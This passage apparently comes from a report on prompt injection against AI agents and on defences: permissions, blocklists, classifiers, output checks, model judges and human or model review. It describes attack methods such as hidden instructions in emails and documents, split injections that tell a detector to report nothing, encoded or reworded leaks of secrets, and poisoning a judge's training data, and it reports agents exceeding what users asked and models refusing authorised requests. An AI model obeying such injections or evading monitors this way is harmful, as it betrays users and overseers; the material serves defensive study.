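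PromptArmor found a similar flaw in two related products. Superhuman Go could read web pages and connect to the user's email, and an injection on a review site made it leak financial figures from an email. Grammarly's flaw was less serious because its assistant appeared to process only the open document and the user's questions, so it was less likely to handle a stranger's text and private data together.

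Vendors nevertheless present the user's permissions as a safeguard. Microsoft states that Copilot, its assistant for Office documents and email, shows only organisational data that the user has permission to view. On a page about Copilot's security, Microsoft says this also helps to contain the damage from prompt injection, because an attacker can reach only what the user can reach. That limit is much better than exposing the whole company's data. But a stranger who emails an employee starts with no access to the company's files, so getting the employee's access is a large gain.

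Aim Security demonstrated this against Copilot in 2025 with an attack called EchoLeak. *EchoLeak* (2025) calls it the first real-world "zero-click" prompt injection exploit in a production system, meaning the victim did not have to do anything. An email from outside made Copilot retrieve data that was not in the email and put it into a request the attacker could observe. The attack did not require Copilot to exceed its user's permissions. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the flaw and knew of no attacks on customers.

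The same survey describes ShadowLeak, in which an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent search a connected Gmail account and send what it found to an outside address. The agent sent the data from the service's servers, so the victim's browser and company network might have had no record of the transfer.

The user's permissions may also be wider than anyone intended. Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* argues that Copilot exposes years of careless file sharing, because it acts as a search engine for everything an employee can technically open. Tightening those permissions reduces what a curious employee can find and what an outside attacker can steal, but the files the employee needs for work remain exposed to both.

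In addition to permissions, Microsoft uses classifiers to detect injections, asks for human approval before actions such as sending email, and removes ways for data to leave.

### Risk to the user and risk to the system

Another of Ayende's commenters, Henry, accepted that the agent had only its user's permissions, but objected that it could use them in ways the user never would. Someone might share a useful-looking prompt with a hidden instruction to buy gift cards and send them to the prompt's author. Or the model might mistakenly multiply a customer's monthly contribution by ten.

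Ayende replied that risk to the user and risk to the system are different problems that need different solutions. If a caller pretending to be her grandson in jail persuades a grandmother to buy gift cards, she has a serious problem, but the bank doesn't. The bank would have a problem if the same call worked on a teller. The on-behalf-of rule, which gives the agent the same permissions as its user, puts the agent in the grandmother's position. The bank or shop can also limit her losses with checks on particular actions. For example, a shop's software can block alcohol sales to customers under 18, whatever the model outputs.

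The distinction helps whoever runs the system separate failures confined to one account from failures that expose everyone. It is less useful when a single text reaches many users. A malicious review might affect every customer whose agent reads it, even though each loss is confined to one account. Jason compared this to cross-site scripting, an attack in which a website passes one visitor's code to other visitors' browsers, and warned that the shop could be legally liable. Superhuman treated the leak as its own problem, disabling the vulnerable features on the Monday after PromptArmor reported it on a Friday night.

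An injection can also spread from user to user. In July 2026, Willison described an attack by Håkon Måløy in which hidden instructions in a source document made Copilot for Word alter the document a user was writing and copy the instructions into it. Anyone who later used that document as a source could pass them on. An assistant could make each copy in a document that its user had permission to edit. By then, Microsoft had had 144 days to work on a fix, but no mitigation covered the whole class of attack.

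Henry still worried about users who are insiders, such as bank employees, personnel staff or developers with temporary access to live systems. Their agents have powers like a bank teller's, and the on-behalf-of rule lets the agents keep them.

Aaron Costello, then at the security company AppOmni, found an example in ServiceNow, which companies use to manage internal support requests. By default, its agents run with the permissions of whoever starts them. Costello created a user who could write support tickets but not read other people's, and had this user submit a ticket containing a prompt injection. When an administrator used an agent on the ticket, the agent copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the user's ticket, where the user could read them. In other tests, an injection got an agent to make a malicious user an administrator. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection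 was on during all of these tests.

ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended, and clarified its documentation. AppOmni sells a product for monitoring such agents, so it has an interest in publicising the danger, but the episode supports Henry's objection. The agent had exactly its user's permissions, and because that user was an administrator, an attack on one person exposed the whole system.

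### Cutting permissions to those of the least trusted source

The rule that David C took from Willison and Bista, that a model keeps only the privileges of whoever wrote the text it is reading, addresses the stranger's email directly. The agent's permissions then depend on what it has read as well as on who is using it. If it has read text from several sources, the cautious interpretation is that it keeps only the permissions that the user and all the sources have in common:

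*R*<sub>agent</sub> = *R*<sub>user</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>2</sub> ∩ … ∩ *R*<sub>n</sub>

Here *R*<sub>1</sub> to *R*<sub>n</sub> are the permissions of the people who wrote the text the agent has read. An agent that has read a colleague's memo can do only what both the colleague and the user may do, and one that has read a stranger's email is limited to what the company would let a stranger do.

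The principle is much older than language models. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) connects defences of this kind with Biba's integrity model, a 1970s scheme for protecting reliable data from unreliable data. In its "low-water-mark" version, a program that reads unreliable data drops to that data's level of trust and can no longer change anything at a higher level.

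The table compares what a dishonest employee and an outside sender would gain from a company's staff email assistant under three sets of permissions. The comparison is for the worst case, in which the model obeys any attacker whose text it reads. A service account belongs to the software itself and, in this example, can access every mailbox.

| Agent's permissions | What a dishonest employee gains | What an outside sender gains |
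|---|---|---|
| Service account | Every colleague's mail | Every mailbox in the company |
| The user's permissions | Nothing new | The user's mailbox, and the power to send mail in the user's name |
| Permissions of the least trusted source | Nothing new | No access to mail, but some influence over the summary the user reads |

Comparing the first and second rows shows the effect of the on-behalf-of rule. With the rule, a dishonest employee gains nothing, and an outside sender can get only one person's mail instead of the whole company's. Only the setup in the third row deals with the outside sender, who can still get the assistant to write a misleading summary.

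The third scheme has to cover more than tools. In the Superhuman case, the assistant had already gathered the private emails by the time it acted on the injection, and the data left when the browser loaded an outside image to display the reply. Withdrawing the assistant's tools after it read the stranger's message would not have stopped the leak. The software must also treat loading an outside image as a way of sending data, and block it.

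The drawback is that the agent loses its permissions just when many users want it to act. After summarising an hour of mail from a dozen senders, it has only the permissions all twelve share, which may be almost none. It can show the summary, since anyone can put text in front of the user by sending an email. But it can't accept the meeting one sender proposed or send the document another requested unless the user starts again or approves the step. In Jason's shop, an agent that had read the reviews could no longer change the cart.

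The problem is worse for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because the screen mixes the website's own buttons with text that strangers have posted. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) notes that treating the whole screen as untrusted would make such an agent useless. It proposes hiding user-written content and showing the agent the rest. Hiding too much may leave the agent unable to read a button, while hiding too little lets an attacker's text reach the model, which breaks the security guarantee.

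Another way to recover some usefulness is to have a second agent read the untrusted text. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), the second agent loses permissions when it reads a web page, while the main agent keeps its own. The main agent receives the result in a sealed form, which it can put in an email but can't inspect without losing permissions too. This lets it send a colleague a summary of the page, but doesn't help when it has to choose its next step based on what the page contains.

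The loss of usefulness therefore varies with the task. Narisetty and colleagues list a reported loss of about 2% for RTBAS, a system that checks tool calls against labels recording where the data came from, although RTBAS relies partly on a model's judgement. Other designs tie permissions to the task. Conseca, another system in their comparison, draws up a policy for each task from trusted information. Kale proposes that the surrounding software record which operation the user requested and that each tool reject any other. This would block a change of email address in a session that began with a request for a summary. Kale's approach is harder to apply when the user asks an agent to complete the action items in a memo, because the user has not named an operation.

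Every scheme based on a text's source must identify who wrote it. Narisetty and colleagues point out that most of them trust whatever the user enters, so they mislabel a stranger's text if someone tricks the user into pasting it in. Henry's shared prompt with the hidden gift-card order would get through this way, with the user's permissions.

Models often make the wrong decision even when told who wrote each text and what the user may do, so providing this information may not spare developers from building this machinery. Siu and colleagues tested ten leading models from spring 2026 on 135 pairs of scenarios in a fictional consulting firm. The model should act in one scenario of each pair and refuse in the other, and it passed only if it got both right. Without information about sources or permissions, the models passed 5.8% of pairs and carried out both requests in 55%. With both kinds of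 information, they passed 49%.

The researchers then calculated what the pass rate would have been if software had blocked every unauthorised action. It would have risen only to 63%, because in the remaining pairs the models had failed to carry out the authorised request. When they gave a reason, it was most often that the data was sensitive, even though the user had permission to use it.

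## Filtering what goes in and what comes out

Limiting an agent's permissions restricts what it can reach, but strangers' text still enters the prompt. A developer can filter the text itself with a program that blocks injections before they reach the model, or one that checks the model's output for secrets. Companies already scan their email for spam and viruses in much the same way.

Filtering covers three techniques. A *blocklist* rejects any text that matches a phrase or pattern from known attacks. An *injection classifier*, which vendors usually call a guardrail, is a model that scores how much a text resembles an injection. An *output check* searches each reply for information the developer knows must stay secret, such as a password in the prompt, so unlike the other two it doesn't have to recognise the attack.

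### How the filters decide

A plain blocklist only checks whether each phrase is present, while a more refined version adds up points. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, assign 3.6 points to an attempt to discard earlier instructions and 2.8 to a request to encode or disguise text. A prompt that does both gets another 2.0, for a total of 8.4. Signs of a harmless context, such as teaching or defensive research, can subtract 1.2 points. The operator can see exactly which rules a blocked text triggered.

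Developers train a classifier on texts labelled as injections or as harmless, and it learns which features separate the two, without handwritten rules. The simplest kind learns a weight for each word or pair of words. More capable ones start from a small pretrained language model, such as RoBERTa, and take context into account. Both produce a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the software blocks a text. A lower threshold catches more attacks but blocks more harmless text.

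An output check needs no training. The software checks every reply against a list of secrets before delivering it. The check is deterministic because the comparison gives the same result however the attacker persuaded the model.

### The case for filters

Liu compares fifteen classifiers in *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) and calls this kind of detector the easiest defence to deploy, because it requires no change to the agent or the model. Developers can therefore add one to a closed model they cannot retrain. A blocklist is even easier to deploy, and it reliably stops text copied from a public collection of attacks.

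Good classifiers also catch attacks that are not on any blocklist. Liu planted injections in the tool results of two simulated environments: AgentDojo, which includes office and banking tasks, and τ-bench, which covers customer service. At a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless tool results, the best detector, from Horizon-Labs, caught 82% of the injections in AgentDojo and all of them in τ-bench. These were static tests, and Liu treats the rates as upper bounds.

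Different filters catch different attacks. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) studied a public game in which players try to get a password out of a model. It tested players' final prompts against three defences: a search for certain words, a second model acting as a checker, and a long warning in the prompt. Only 14.5% of the attacks failed against all three, so each defence stopped some attacks that another missed. Among players who faced all three at once, 2.9% to 6.4% won, depending on the version of the game.

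Pfister and colleagues also simulated ending a session after three blocked attempts. This stopped 75% of the attacks that had got past every filter, because the attackers had set off the filters several times before succeeding. Even a filter that an attacker can eventually beat may therefore alert the defender first. The researchers work for Lakera, a security company, but this argument doesn't depend on its products.

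### Rephrasing a blocked request

David C warns that an attacker can always reword a phrase that a blocklist catches. The automated attacker built by Deep and colleagues did this. Its request for the "system prompt" was refused, but one for the "prompt instructions" got a partial answer. It kept the second wording, changed the pretext and soon obtained almost the whole prompt.

In practice, a classifier's performance depends heavily on how closely new text resembles its training examples. Classifiers are supposed to catch rephrased attacks because these should still resemble those examples.

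### Classifiers on unfamiliar data

Akinrele and Gowda trained several classifiers on 694 prompts from three public datasets, then tested them on other prompts from the same datasets and on three other collections. They also tested LLM Guard, an off-the-shelf scanner, without retraining it. The table shows the share of attacks each detector caught when 5% of harmless prompts caused a false alarm. RoBERTa and DeBERTa are small language models that the researchers trained further for this task.

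| Test prompts | Word weights | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | LLM Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as the training data | 62% | 96% | 94% | 27% |
| Harmful requests from another source | 28% | 58% | 52% | 21% |
| Injections, mixed with harmless prompts that resemble them | 54% | 35% | 60% | 0.3% |
| Injections, mixed with ordinary harmless prompts | 15% | 31% | 29% | 33% |

RoBERTa caught nearly every attack from familiar sources but fewer than a third of those in the last collection. No detector did best on every collection. The crude word weights beat RoBERTa on the third collection, which Akinrele and Gowda attribute to the telltale words in its attacks. LLM Guard did best on the last collection but caught almost nothing when the harmless prompts contained suspicious words. DeBERTa's 60% averages three training runs whose results varied widely.

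The training set was small, and two of its three sources supplied harmful requests instead of injections. Part of the decline therefore comes from using a detector trained largely on jailbreaks to find injections, the mistake Willison warned about. A larger and better-matched training set might have reduced the decline.

But Liu found similar declines among detectors that developers can download today. PIGuard caught 95% of the injections in a benchmark called BIPIA and 2% of those in AgentDojo, at a false alarm rate of 1% on both. Its training data included 1,116 examples from BIPIA, though not the attacks used in this test.

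Training on an attack did not help PIGuard detect it inside a tool result. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts and not inside tool results. It caught 52% of the tool results that contained those attacks and 56% of the ones that contained attacks absent from its training data. Liu concludes that the form of the training examples matters more than the attack strings. This would also explain the success of the Horizon-Labs detector, whose developers trained it on instructions planted in documents and tool results. Buyers can test a detector on tool results from their own agent, since a benchmark score may only show that the detector's training data resembled the benchmark.

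None of these attacks adapted to the detector. Nasr and colleagues report that their adaptive attacks, which defeated spotlighting, also had success rates above 90% against commercial detectors.

### Harmless text that looks like an attack

Filters also block harmless text. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a detector that scored above 0.98 out of 1 on familiar data, using a measure that counts both missed attacks and false alarms. It still blocked about a third of a set of harmless security-related prompts collected from public sources.

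Shire and Kim tried every threshold on three detectors, and none gave a score of at least 0.95 while keeping false alarms on these prompts to 10% or less. Training on harmless lookalikes almost eliminated false alarms on similar lookalikes but left many on the prompts from public sources. The researchers chose the prompts to provoke false alarms, so a company's ordinary traffic should cause fewer.

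A single false alarm can stop an agent's whole task. In Liu's tests, PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a tool result reporting only that a password had been updated. At its default threshold, it flagged 30% of the harmless tool results in AgentDojo, enough to stop 60% of the tasks.

Some newer detectors avoid over-blocking. The Horizon-Labs detector and both versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged less than 1% of harmless tool results in each environment. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that the LLaDA-Guard model flagged none of a set of harmless prompts containing words typical of injections, while the Granite model flagged 10.6% of those with three such words. Over-blocking is therefore a fault of particular detectors, and buyers can measure it before deploying one.

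### Harmful requests with nothing to flag

Some injections contain no suspicious wording. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, gave an agent a secret token and a web page to summarise. The page contained an instruction that, if followed, would send the token to an outside server. GPT-4o never complied when the instruction was worded openly, in any of ten styles. When Rahman and Kim presented the same leak as a routine technical step, such as filling in a required field, GPT-4o sent the token in 40% of attempts overall, and every time with the two most effective versions.

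A blocklist has nothing to match in such a page, because the page never mentions secrets or earlier instructions. A classifier may still detect the attack. Rahman and Kim tried a separate detector that flagged all of these disguised instructions with no false alarms. But Liu found that nearly all detectors missed most injections that ask the model to do an unrelated, harmless task. PIGuard caught 93% of these in the BIPIA benchmark, on which it was trained, but no other detector caught more than 39%.

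A classifier that sees only the text can't judge every case correctly. In Siu and colleagues' memo test, the right action depended only on who wrote the memo, so a classifier that isn't told the author must give both versions the same score.

Output filters have the same difficulty, because an email that forwards the sales figures to a stranger looks like the messages employees send every day.

### The Swept AI study

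An output check avoids these difficulties because it searches the model's output for the secret instead of trying to detect the attack. The strongest published result for this approach comes from the April 2026 study by Deep and colleagues at the company Swept AI and the University of Michigan. They compared nine configurations of the same chatbot, whose system prompt contained an authentication token, a database access ID and an escalation code.

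Gemini 2.5 Pro ran both the chatbot and the attacker, with its built-in safety filters turned off. The attacker sent ten prompts per round. It then rewrote its highest-scoring prompts, looked for patterns in the chatbot's replies and tried strategies it had seldom used. It could continue for up to 500 rounds.

A program scored each reply, adding 0.30 for each secret that appeared word for word, 0.10 for the chatbot's name, and 0.05 for each run of seven or more words copied from the system prompt. Any score above zero counted as a leak. The researchers considered a defence broken at 0.9, the score for revealing all three secrets.

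| Defence | Round in which it broke |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Input filter (a blocklist and a model used as a classifier) | 39 |
| Security rules in the prompt | 49 |
| Delimiters | 84 |
| Priority labels | 247 |
| Sandwich defence | 277 |
| All defences except the output check | Not broken in 500 rounds, but fragments leaked |
| Output check alone | No leaks in 500 rounds |
| All defences, including the output check | No leaks in 500 rounds |

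The attacker would get almost nothing for dozens or hundreds of rounds, then get the secrets in a single reply. After 25 rounds, the sandwich defence had leaked only a fragment of the prompt.

Deep and colleagues ran the two configurations with an output check three times each, for 500 rounds, and report no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Six runs of 5,000 attacks would total 30,000, so the published figure may be for each configuration separately. They conclude that developers must enforce security in ordinary software and not rely on the model under attack.

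### How the study counted leaks

The output check blocked any reply that contained part of the system prompt. The scoring program searched replies for the secrets, the chatbot's name and longer passages, all from the system prompt, so a reply that passed the check would score zero almost by definition. If the chatbot had written the token backwards, the reply would have passed the check, reached the attacker and counted as a successful defence.

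Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both the check and the scoring miss reworded secrets, and that an attacker can evade them by having the model encode a secret or spell it out one character at a time. For future work, they suggest adding an evaluator that considers meaning.

The scoring also gave the attacker no reason to keep or refine a prompt that produced a disguised secret, because such a prompt earned no points. Even thousands of attempts therefore did little to test whether disguised secrets could get past the check. The result is good evidence that exact matching stops word-for-word leaks, but it doesn't show how often a secret could have escaped in another form.

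The seventh row of the table also makes the check's contribution harder to judge. No secrets leaked when the other defences were combined without the check, so adding it stopped only the fragments. Deep and colleagues did not measure how many legitimate replies the check blocked. Because it rejects replies that contain parts of the system prompt, it could block a legitimate answer that happens to repeat a phrase from the prompt.

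Six of the seven researchers have addresses at Swept AI, which sells tests of AI defences. The paper recommends keeping sensitive AI systems away from the public until tools like Swept AI's have verified their safeguards. The company has more to gain commercially from the finding that defences fail under long testing than from the success of the output check, which any programmer can write in a few lines.

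### Secrets in disguise

The paper also states that nobody had previously tested output filtering against an attacker who adapts. But Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, had tried to extract system prompts protected by a similar check. The check returned an empty reply whenever the model's answer shared five consecutive words with the system prompt. This cut the success rate of their original attacks to zero on three models, including GPT-4.

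The researchers then asked models to alter their answers in ways an attacker could later undo. They counted an attack as successful if it recovered at least 90% of the prompt. Alpaca-7B, the smallest of the three models tested, could barely follow the request, and the check stopped nearly every attack. An average of 35% of attacks succeeded with Vicuna-33B, and between 68% and 80% succeeded with Llama-2-chat-70B, depending on the set of prompts.

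These models are old, but the pattern is a bad sign for output checks, because a model that is better at following instructions is also better at disguising its output on request. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito saw the same weakness in a real product, Microsoft's Bing Chat. It did not reveal its system prompt when asked in English, probably because of an output filter, but did so in Japanese. In the Gandalf game, a player got past a word search by asking for the password in reverse.

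A developer can extend the check to cover known disguises. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) describes a team that considered searching for the secret spelled letter by letter or with different capitalisation. But a list of disguises, like a list of forbidden phrases, misses anything that isn't on it. Rahman and Kim tested a guard that undid several encodings before searching for the secret. When they used a simple cipher the guard was not built for, every leak got through. The model they tested could reliably produce five of the six encodings they tried.

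Chauhan and Revankar (2026) point out in *Caught in the Act(ivation)* that an attacker might also extract a secret one character per reply, so that each reply looks harmless. They propose keeping a running estimate of how much a conversation has revealed, but have tested this only on 50 synthetic conversations.

In principle, a reply can reveal a secret without containing any form of it. Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, put a four-digit PIN in the prompt of a small open model, Qwen3-8B, and asked for lists of random even numbers. The PIN slightly changed which numbers the model was likely to choose. The researchers discarded any list containing the PIN, a rearrangement of its digits or a number that differed from it by one digit. They then calculated which of the 10,000 possible PINs made the remaining lists most probable.

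Bhardwaj and colleagues identified 24 of 50 PINs exactly, using about 20 lists per PIN. The method requires a copy of the model and close knowledge of the prompt, and they tried it only on short numbers, so it is no immediate threat to a typical chatbot. Even so, a secret is not guaranteed to be safe just because no reply contains it.

### Which outputs software can check exactly

An exact check works well when a disguise would make the output useless to the attacker. The patient-number check in Quarkslab's medical assistant is an example. A disguised number would have got past a search for forbidden numbers, but it wouldn't have retrieved anyone's record. The same is true of web addresses, because data sent to a disguised address never reaches the attacker. This is why a list of permitted destinations stopped every leak in Rahman and Kim's tests, however the model had encoded the token.

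A disguised password is useful to an attacker, who can decode it. An output check is still worth having for passwords, since it takes few resources and catches a model that reveals one by accident or under a simple attack. It can also work as an alarm. Chauhan and Revankar plant fake credentials in the prompt. No legitimate reply should contain one, so a reply that does suggests an attack. Deep and colleagues recommend keeping real credentials out of the prompt, so that the model can't reveal them, and letting a separate service carry out the operations that need them.

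Software can't check most of what a model writes by comparing it with a stored string, because no such string exists. It can check that a CV screener returns a whole number from 0 to 10 and reject any other reply, so an injection can't make the screener send the recruiter a false message. But the software can't determine whether an applicant given a 9 deserved it. Nor can it detect a misleading summary, a bad recommendation or an email that reveals confidential plans in new words. To catch these, a person or another model has to judge what the output means.

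## Having a second model or a person check each action

Some developers add a reviewer to judge what an agent's output means before it can do any harm. The agent proposes an action, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and the software carries it out only if a second model or a person approves.

A reviewer can compare an action with what the user asked for, which classifiers that score text for signs of injection usually can't do. If the user only wanted a summary of the morning's mail, sending an email with the sales figures is suspicious, even if the email looks ordinary. Many companies require a second signature on large payments for much the same reason. The person who prepared the payment may have been careless or deceived, and a colleague who hasn't seen it before is unlikely to make the same mistake.

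### Willison's case against adding more AI

Willison published *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI* on 17 September 2022, five days after he named prompt injection. He wrote that more AI was one of the most common remedies people proposed. Some wanted a model to check the incoming text for attacks, and others wanted one to check the output for signs of subversion. He granted that such ideas sound promising and that it is easy to think of an example where they work.

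The first objection is that the checker also reads the attacker's text, so a second check adds little if the same text can persuade both the checker and the model it is checking. For example, Marco Bueno wrote an injection in two parts. One part was addressed to the model doing the work, and the other told the detector to report that nothing was wrong.

Willison also objected that a model's verdicts come with no guarantee. With parameterised queries, the protection is guaranteed, and the fix is obvious when a programmer forgets to use them somewhere. A developer who patches a hole with another model cannot know whether the patch covers every case, because nobody fully understands what these models can do, including the companies that make them. Willison expected attackers to find any remaining gap, since anyone who can write English can attempt an injection and adapt other people's successful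 ones.

A checker that never saw the attacker's text, or that had learned to disregard instructions in it, would weaken the first objection but not the second, because developers would still have to estimate the checker's reliability from tests. Willison ended by saying he hoped he was wrong, and he allowed that a defence that works 95% of the time may be good enough for some applications and that a person might have to approve especially dangerous actions.

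### The reply from a maker of checkers

*Three years later* (Zabihi, 2025) is the most direct reply. Alan Zabihi is co-founder and chief executive of Superagent, which makes models that guard other models. He thinks Willison was mostly right about the checkers of 2022. Some were small classifiers that labelled text malicious or harmless and made many mistakes. Others were general models such as GPT-3, prompted to act as filters, and the tricks that worked on the main model worked on them too.

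Zabihi argues that today's checkers are of a different kind. Developers train them only for defence, so that they reason about what an action is meant to do and what it would cause. Vendors retrain them as new attacks appear, and the checkers adapt to each customer's traffic by learning what is normal there. They examine the agent's inputs, tool calls and outputs, and log their decisions so that staff can audit them.

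He concedes that such systems will never be completely secure, because they work by probability, but adds that ordinary software never has been either. Willison (2025) had already rejected that comparison in June, again citing parameterised queries, and wrote that it is reasonable to want a fix that always works when applied correctly. How much failure is tolerable is a separate question, and differs between a shopping assistant and a hospital.

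Zabihi's post gives the vendor's view, with no test results to show that the new checkers are better. The general idea is still plausible. Liu's comparison of detectors found that the right training examples made a large difference to how many injections a detector caught. But several purpose-trained detectors did badly when Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks. In the results Willison reproduces from that study, PIGuard was the most resistant of the four text-screening detectors, yet 71% of the automated attacks still succeeded against it. Zabihi could fairly answer that PIGuard is a small text classifier, a kind he also criticises, and not a model that reasons about actions.

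### Research on fooling model judges

Researchers have studied a method closely related to the checking model, called "LLM-as-a-judge", in which a language model grades another system's output, for example by scoring an essay or deciding whether an answer is safe. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026) screened 863 works on the subject for *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* and reviewed 45 in detail.

Their survey supports Willison's first objection. Attackers have fooled judges from every major family of models by manipulating either the text under review or the judge's training. One attack, JudgeDeceiver, had average success rates between 89% and 99% against four open models, and two others reached 100% against some small open models. Versions of JudgeDeceiver prepared on a small open model also fooled Claude 3 Sonnet in 88% of cases and GPT-4 in 79%, so keeping a checker private gives only limited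 protection.

Some judges resisted attacks better than others. In Maloyan and Namiot's study, attacks had average success rates of 50% to 68% against open models and 27% to 44% against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Committees of seven models with different designs cut the rate to between 10% and 19%. Another team trained a judge specifically to reject one family of tricks and reduced its errors on them almost to zero, which lends Zabihi some support. The team also found that larger general-purpose judges could be easier to fool, apparently because they worked out their own answer and gave less weight to the one they were supposed to grade.

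Repeatedly retraining a checker can give attackers a way to influence it. One finding was that an attacker who controlled 1% of a judge's training data could triple the score the judge gave to the attacker's own output. Zabihi wants checkers to learn from live traffic, some of which attackers write. A vendor can screen the data first, but the screening then becomes part of the defence.

Al Masoud and colleagues do not give a failure rate that a buyer could apply to an agent's reviewer. Many of the models are two or more years old, and most of the judges were grading the quality of text, not deciding whether to allow an action. A judge also has to read the attacker's text to grade it, while a reviewer of actions may not have to read that text.

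The results with committees suggest that several checkers are better than one, but how they are arranged matters. In *CourtGuard* (Wu and Maslowski, 2025), one copy of a model argued that a text was an injection, another argued that it was harmless, and a third gave the verdict, as in a trial. Wu and Maslowski compared this panel with a single copy of the same model asked directly, using 5,000 injections from a public email-hacking challenge and 330 harmless prompts containing words typical of injections.

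| Model | Attacks caught by one copy | Attacks caught by the panel | Harmless texts passed by one copy | Harmless texts passed by the panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 74% | 58% | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 8B | 60% | 15% | 91% | 95% |
| Phi-4-mini | 17% | 26% | 99% | 99% |

With two of the models, the panel raised fewer false alarms but missed many more attacks. Wu and Maslowski suggest that hearing the defence's argument makes the judge more hesitant to flag an attack. Their panel also used three copies of one model, which had the same blind spots, whereas Maloyan and Namiot's committees combined seven different models. Because the models were small and the tests static, the results in the table are a reason for caution about this design but don't rule out panels in general.

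### Asking a person

Many developers who distrust a second model would rather ask the user. The user knows what they wanted, will bear the consequences, and is unlikely to obey text in a web page just because it is phrased as an instruction. Even critics of model checkers recommend human approval for some purposes. In security guidance from October 2025, which Willison praised, Meta said that an agent should have human approval or some other reliable check if it needs to read untrusted text, reach sensitive data, and change things or communicate, all in one session.

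Having a person check each action is difficult because an agent has to ask so often. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reads and edits the files in a software project and runs commands on the programmer's computer. For its first year or so, it asked permission by default before running a command or changing a file, and a long task could produce dozens of requests. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, users approved 93% of the requests. The company blamed "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

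Most of the commands are harmless and deserve approval, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) put the rate at 97%. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for whole tasks, so they were evidently willing to say no. Part of the gap is probably because a plan gives a programmer more to disagree with than a request to list some files.

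Users' settings are harder to explain away. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written standing rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. The constant requests had given people a reason to turn off the approval step, which then no longer protected them.

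In October 2025, OpenAI tried a different arrangement in its ChatGPT Atlas browser, a "watch mode" in which the agent was supposed to work on a sensitive site only while the user kept that tab open, and pause if they switched away. Willison compared this to a driver-assistance system that requires hands on the wheel. When he tried it on GitHub and a banking site, the agent kept working after he switched to another application. He also thought it unfair to make ordinary users responsible for security decisions, because he had often seen them struggle with such decisions.

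### How auto mode reviews an action

Anthropic responded to approval fatigue by giving the reviewer's job to a model. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced the feature on 24 March as a preview for Team plan customers. It became available to all users on 10 July and became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August. In October, Anthropic began extending the default to most of its other Claude apps.

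The software allows file reads and searches without review because they can't change anything. It also allows edits inside the project folder without review, since programmers can inspect and undo them with their usual tools. Most other actions, such as running commands, fetching web pages and using outside services, go to a classifier. In the March version, the classifier was the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 working from a long set of written rules.

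The classifier works in two stages. It first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block if in doubt. It reviews the same material again only if the first answer is "block", this time reasoning in writing before it decides. It is instructed to judge a command by what it would do, however harmless it looks, and to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A request to tidy up some branches (parallel versions of a project) therefore doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them from a shared server.

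When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops and asks the user.

To make the classifier harder to persuade, its designers let it see the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the web pages, files and other results that the agent has read. They also hide the agent's explanations, because a misled agent might write a convincing justification. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to an outside address, and the agent tries to do so. The classifier can refuse without reading the file, because the user never asked for the passwords to be sent anywhere.

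This largely answers Willison's first objection. An injection like Bueno's can't influence the classifier directly, because the classifier never receives it. The attacker still has some influence, since the hijacked agent writes the actions that the classifier checks, and the attacker can try to steer the agent towards actions that look routine.

Hiding the text also has a drawback. If the agent asks to cancel a particular job on a shared computer, the classifier can't tell whether the job's number came from a reliable source or the agent guessed it. The memo test by Siu and colleagues would pose a similar problem. The right action there depended on who had written a list of action items, and a reviewer that never sees the memo can't check its author. Anthropic accepted this drawback after trying the alternatives. Showing the classifier everything made it worse at catching unauthorised actions,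 and hiding the user's messages as well made it block things the user had plainly requested.

A separate detector does read the incoming text. If it finds something that looks like an injection, it adds a warning before the agent sees the text. To succeed, an attack then has to get past the detector, mislead the agent and produce an action that the classifier allows:

*P*(success) = *P*(detector misses) × *P*(agent obeys, given a miss) × *P*(classifier allows, given both)

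Multiplying the separately measured failure rates of three layers gives a small number, but it is the correct combined rate only if the failures are independent. That assumption is unsafe because an attacker looks for unusual text that defeats all three layers together.

### Two kinds of mistake

Anthropic tested the March version on three sets of actions. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, for example by using a password it happened to find.

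The post calls 17% "the honest number". In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier recognised the danger but interpreted something the user had said too broadly. For example, it treated a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. In these cases the agent overstepped while trying to help, and no attacker was involved.

According to Anthropic, whether auto mode is good enough depends on what a user did before. It was a large improvement for someone who had switched off every check, but arguably a step backwards for someone who read each request carefully. That left open the question of how many users were reading carefully.

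### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

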